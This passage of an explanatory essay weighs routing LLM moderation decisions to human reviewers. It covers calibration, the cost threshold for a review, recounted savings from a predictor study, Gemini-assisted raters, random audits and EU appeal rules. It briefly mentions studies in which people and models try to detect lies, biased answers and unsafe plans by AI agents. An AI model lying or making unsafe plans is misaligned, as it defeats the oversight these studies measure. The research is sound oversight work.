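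*Safety-Flag* measured both properties on about 1,400 items from seven datasets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with one fitted number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but left the ranking unchanged, so a platform that always reviews the least confident fifth of drafts would still review the same posts. The correction matters to a platform that weighs the probability of an error against the cost of a review.

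Setting aside the half of the items a model was least confident about lowered its error rate on the rest. This held for every model, but some benefited much more than others. An average can also hide a serious failure. Llama 3.1 was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful content (a calibration error of 0.03) but badly calibrated on permitted content (0.73), because it flagged most of it with high confidence. Confidence routing would send few of those false removals to a person. The general-purpose models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

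### When a review is worth its cost

A platform should send a case to a person if the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the cost of the review. If a wrong decision costs $L$ and a review costs $R$, that means

$$L\,(h - m) > R$$

where $h$ and $m$ are now the chances that the person and the model get this case right. For the 200 uncertain cases in the example, $h - m$ is 0.15, so a $1 review is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $6.70. For the 800 confident cases, $h - m$ is negative, and even a free review would do harm. Errors also differ in cost. A platform might reasonably let a model remove suspected spam at 80% confidence, yet ask for a person at 95% before it disables someone's account.

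In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at Zefr, tried to improve the estimate of $m$. They trained a simple second model to predict when an LLM moderator is wrong. Its inputs are the probabilities the LLM gives to its possible answers, the LLM's stated confidence, and whether the LLM answered that the evidence or the rule was too unclear to decide. The last input can also help a platform choose where to send a case. An experienced reviewer may be able to resolve missing evidence, but the people who write the policy need to clarify an unclear rule.

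Bachar and colleagues tested their predictor on 1,680 English texts from OpenAI and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They compared it with three simpler rules based on the LLM's answer probabilities: the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and how widely the probabilities were spread. On the texts, they report costs 29% to 71% lower than with the best simple rule, depending on the LLM. On the videos, costs were up to 44% lower for six of the nine LLMs and no lower for the other three.

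These savings are overstated because the cost formula counts each caught error twice. A caught error no longer adds to the cost of missed errors, and the formula then subtracts its cost again. The largest reported saving was for GPT-4o-mini on the texts, where the test contained 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. The published scores make it possible to recount the costs, using one missed error as the unit:

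| | No review | Best simple rule | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors sent to people | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors missed | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Total cost if a review costs 0.64 | 150 | 245 | 140 |
| Total cost if a review costs 0.10 | 150 | 66 | 60 |

The predictor finds almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But at the experiment's cost ratio (0.64), it saves only about 7% compared with no review, and the simple rule costs more than it saves.

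Even the 7% holds only if reviewers correct every error they receive and never overturn a correct decision. The 148 reviews cost as much as 95 missed errors, so reviewers would have to correct at least 95 of the 105 errors, or about 90%, to cover that cost. Few reviewers in the experiments on machine suggestions came close to that.

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, routing some cases to human reviewers easily pays off. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business a company loses when dissatisfied customers leave. That estimate omits most of the harm to users whose posts are wrongly removed or who see threats that should have been removed. A platform that counted this harm would send more cases to human reviewers.

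### An experiment in which routing worked

Jain and colleagues also tested routing in their October 2025 study for Google DeepMind, in which paid raters checked sentences written by Gemini. Three specially trained raters had judged each of the 1,918 sentences in the test set to supply the reference answer.

The AI rater, which also served as the raters' assistant, was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without help, and the analysis included an average of 5.5 of their ratings per sentence.

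| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters without help | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters without help | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with the majority of unaided raters deciding the 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of unaided raters 71.3%, so routing those sentences to people produced about 30 more right answers. When people judged every sentence, those with AI assistance did better than those without it but worse than the AI rater alone. Routing did better than both people judging every sentence and the AI rater alone, but only because the AI rater still judged the sentences it was good at.

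Across all the uncertain sentences, search results with quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only significant gain among nine kinds of assistance. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%). Raters who read two opposing AI arguments scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below raters without help. This is discouraging for the proposal to help Community Notes raters with debates between models, although Jain and colleagues hadn't trained their model to argue both sides, and the debates were very long. In a separate test, offering raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for being accurate did not significantly raise accuracy.

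The figures for routing are probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters with quotations took part in a later round that was open to people who had already done the task. By the time assistance no longer helped, individual raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing reached 90.3%.

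### Why it often fails

Two follow-up projects led by Rishub Jain, a co-first author on the DeepMind study, found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which covered subjects from exam questions to detecting deception, the best routing rule got 69.3% right and GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9%. The difference is about four answers out of 952, too few to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The questions where the model was least confident were hard, but most were even harder for unaided people, who scored 28.4% on them compared with the model's 37.7%.

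Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched, such as spotting lies, biased answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three raters got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached 78.0%.

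None of the real routers came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

The main problem was ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker guide, at 64%. The gap between 65.3% and 78.0% also overstates what a better router could achieve, because some of the raters' right answers were lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing would be right on half of the model's errors, but no router could predict which ones.

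Raters with assistance were also less useful as a check on the model. Those who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to these conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed, but the pattern fits the experiments on machine suggestions.

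Despite these results, a second model may not be a good substitute for the person. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions, and each model's failures overlapped less with people's. Perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9% on the questions held back for testing, compared with 78.1–79.1% for a model paired with people.

The DeepMind experiment had two advantages: it covered a single task for which confidence was a good guide, and people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the cases they received. But Shi and colleagues fitted each routing rule to a mixture of very different tasks. A platform would probably do better with separate thresholds for spam, nudity and hate speech than with one for everything.

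Any threshold also goes out of date. If the next model gets 80% of the 200 uncertain cases right, the platform in the example pays for 200 human reviews with no gain in accuracy. Another model may also use the confidence scale differently, so a company that switches models, as Meta did, has to measure both again. People change too, as the DeepMind raters did with practice.

### Errors that reach nobody

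With confidence routing, people can't correct errors that the model makes confidently. The 1,000-case example has 16 such errors. In the DeepMind study, the AI rater made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. More than half therefore went unreviewed, even though the rater's confidence was well calibrated.

Routing also determines which cases get human labels. In the example, the model is wrong on 35% of the reviewed cases but only 8.6% of all cases, so a developer who looks only at reviewed cases will greatly overestimate its overall error rate. If the next model is trained only on the 200 uncertain cases, it has no human labels to learn from for the other 80%. If the developer labels those remaining cases with the current model's decisions, its 16 confident errors enter the training data as correct answers.

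Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that closely resembled posts it had, and judged about 35% of them harmful. A developer who treated unlabelled posts as permitted would give a model the wrong answer for about a third of these posts, which are among the most useful examples for learning the boundary between permitted and prohibited content. Majumdar and colleagues did not train a model on Bluesky's labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

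### How a random audit helps

The random sample of blind judgments that keeps a platform's tests independent can also reduce both of these problems if it includes the model's confident decisions. Suppose the platform audits a random 40 of the 800 confident cases and still reviews all 200 uncertain ones. Each audited case represents 20 confident cases, so it should count 20 times in any estimate. On average, the audit finds 0.8 errors, and multiplying by 20 gives the 16 errors among all the confident cases. Adding the 70 errors among the uncertain cases gives the correct total of 86.

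The same weights can correct the training data. Without them, uncertain cases would supply 83% of the human labels but only make up 20% of the posts. Weighting the labels restores the normal mix, so the next model trains on a representative set of posts, including some that the current model confidently got wrong.

Forty cases are far too few to measure a 2% error rate, but a large platform can easily audit more. A sample of 1,000 confident decisions with 20 errors puts the true rate between about 1.3% and 3.1%. The errors may also reveal a pattern, such as the removal of posts that quote abuse to condemn it. The platform can then search for that pattern among the decisions it did not audit.

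The auditors have to be much more accurate than ordinary reviewers. If people who are 80% accurate check those 1,000 decisions, they will dispute about 212 of them, and the model will be right in 196 of those cases. A platform therefore needs experts to settle the disagreements before it counts them as model errors or trains on them.

An audit also leaves most individual mistakes in place. If it covers 5% of decisions, 19 out of 20 confident errors still take effect. It can easily miss rare errors. A problem that affects one decision in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Taking extra samples from less common languages or high-risk topics would help, as long as the platform weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

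### What a person can repair on appeal

A confident error can also reach a person if a user complains. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to handle complaints about their moderation decisions. Users can challenge a removal, and people who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up. Article 20(6), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automation alone.

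This rule applies to the complaint, so a model may still make the original decision alone. The wording doesn't clearly require a person to judge every complaint from scratch. A platform could have a model draft the reply and an employee approve it, which would bring back the risk of automation bias at the stage meant to catch the model's mistakes.

If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also send the complainant a reasoned decision and tell them about out-of-court dispute settlement. A reviewer can therefore restore a post or an account, remove a post that the model wrongly left up, and explain why. But the reviewer can't recover the audience a post lost while it was down, or undo the harm from a threat that stayed online for a week.

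Reviewers who see only appealed removals can't help users who never appeal. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts, users appeal a fifth of the removals, and reviewers reverse 80% of those. The platform restores 160 posts and 840 stay down. Perfect reviewers would restore only 40 more, whereas doubling the share of removals that users appeal would restore another 160. Clear notices and a simple appeal form may therefore restore more posts than better reviewers would.

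Appeal verdicts are also unrepresentative training data, because they cover only decisions that someone noticed, cared about and knew how to contest. They leave out missed violations that nobody reported, so a platform that trains on appeals still needs the random audit.
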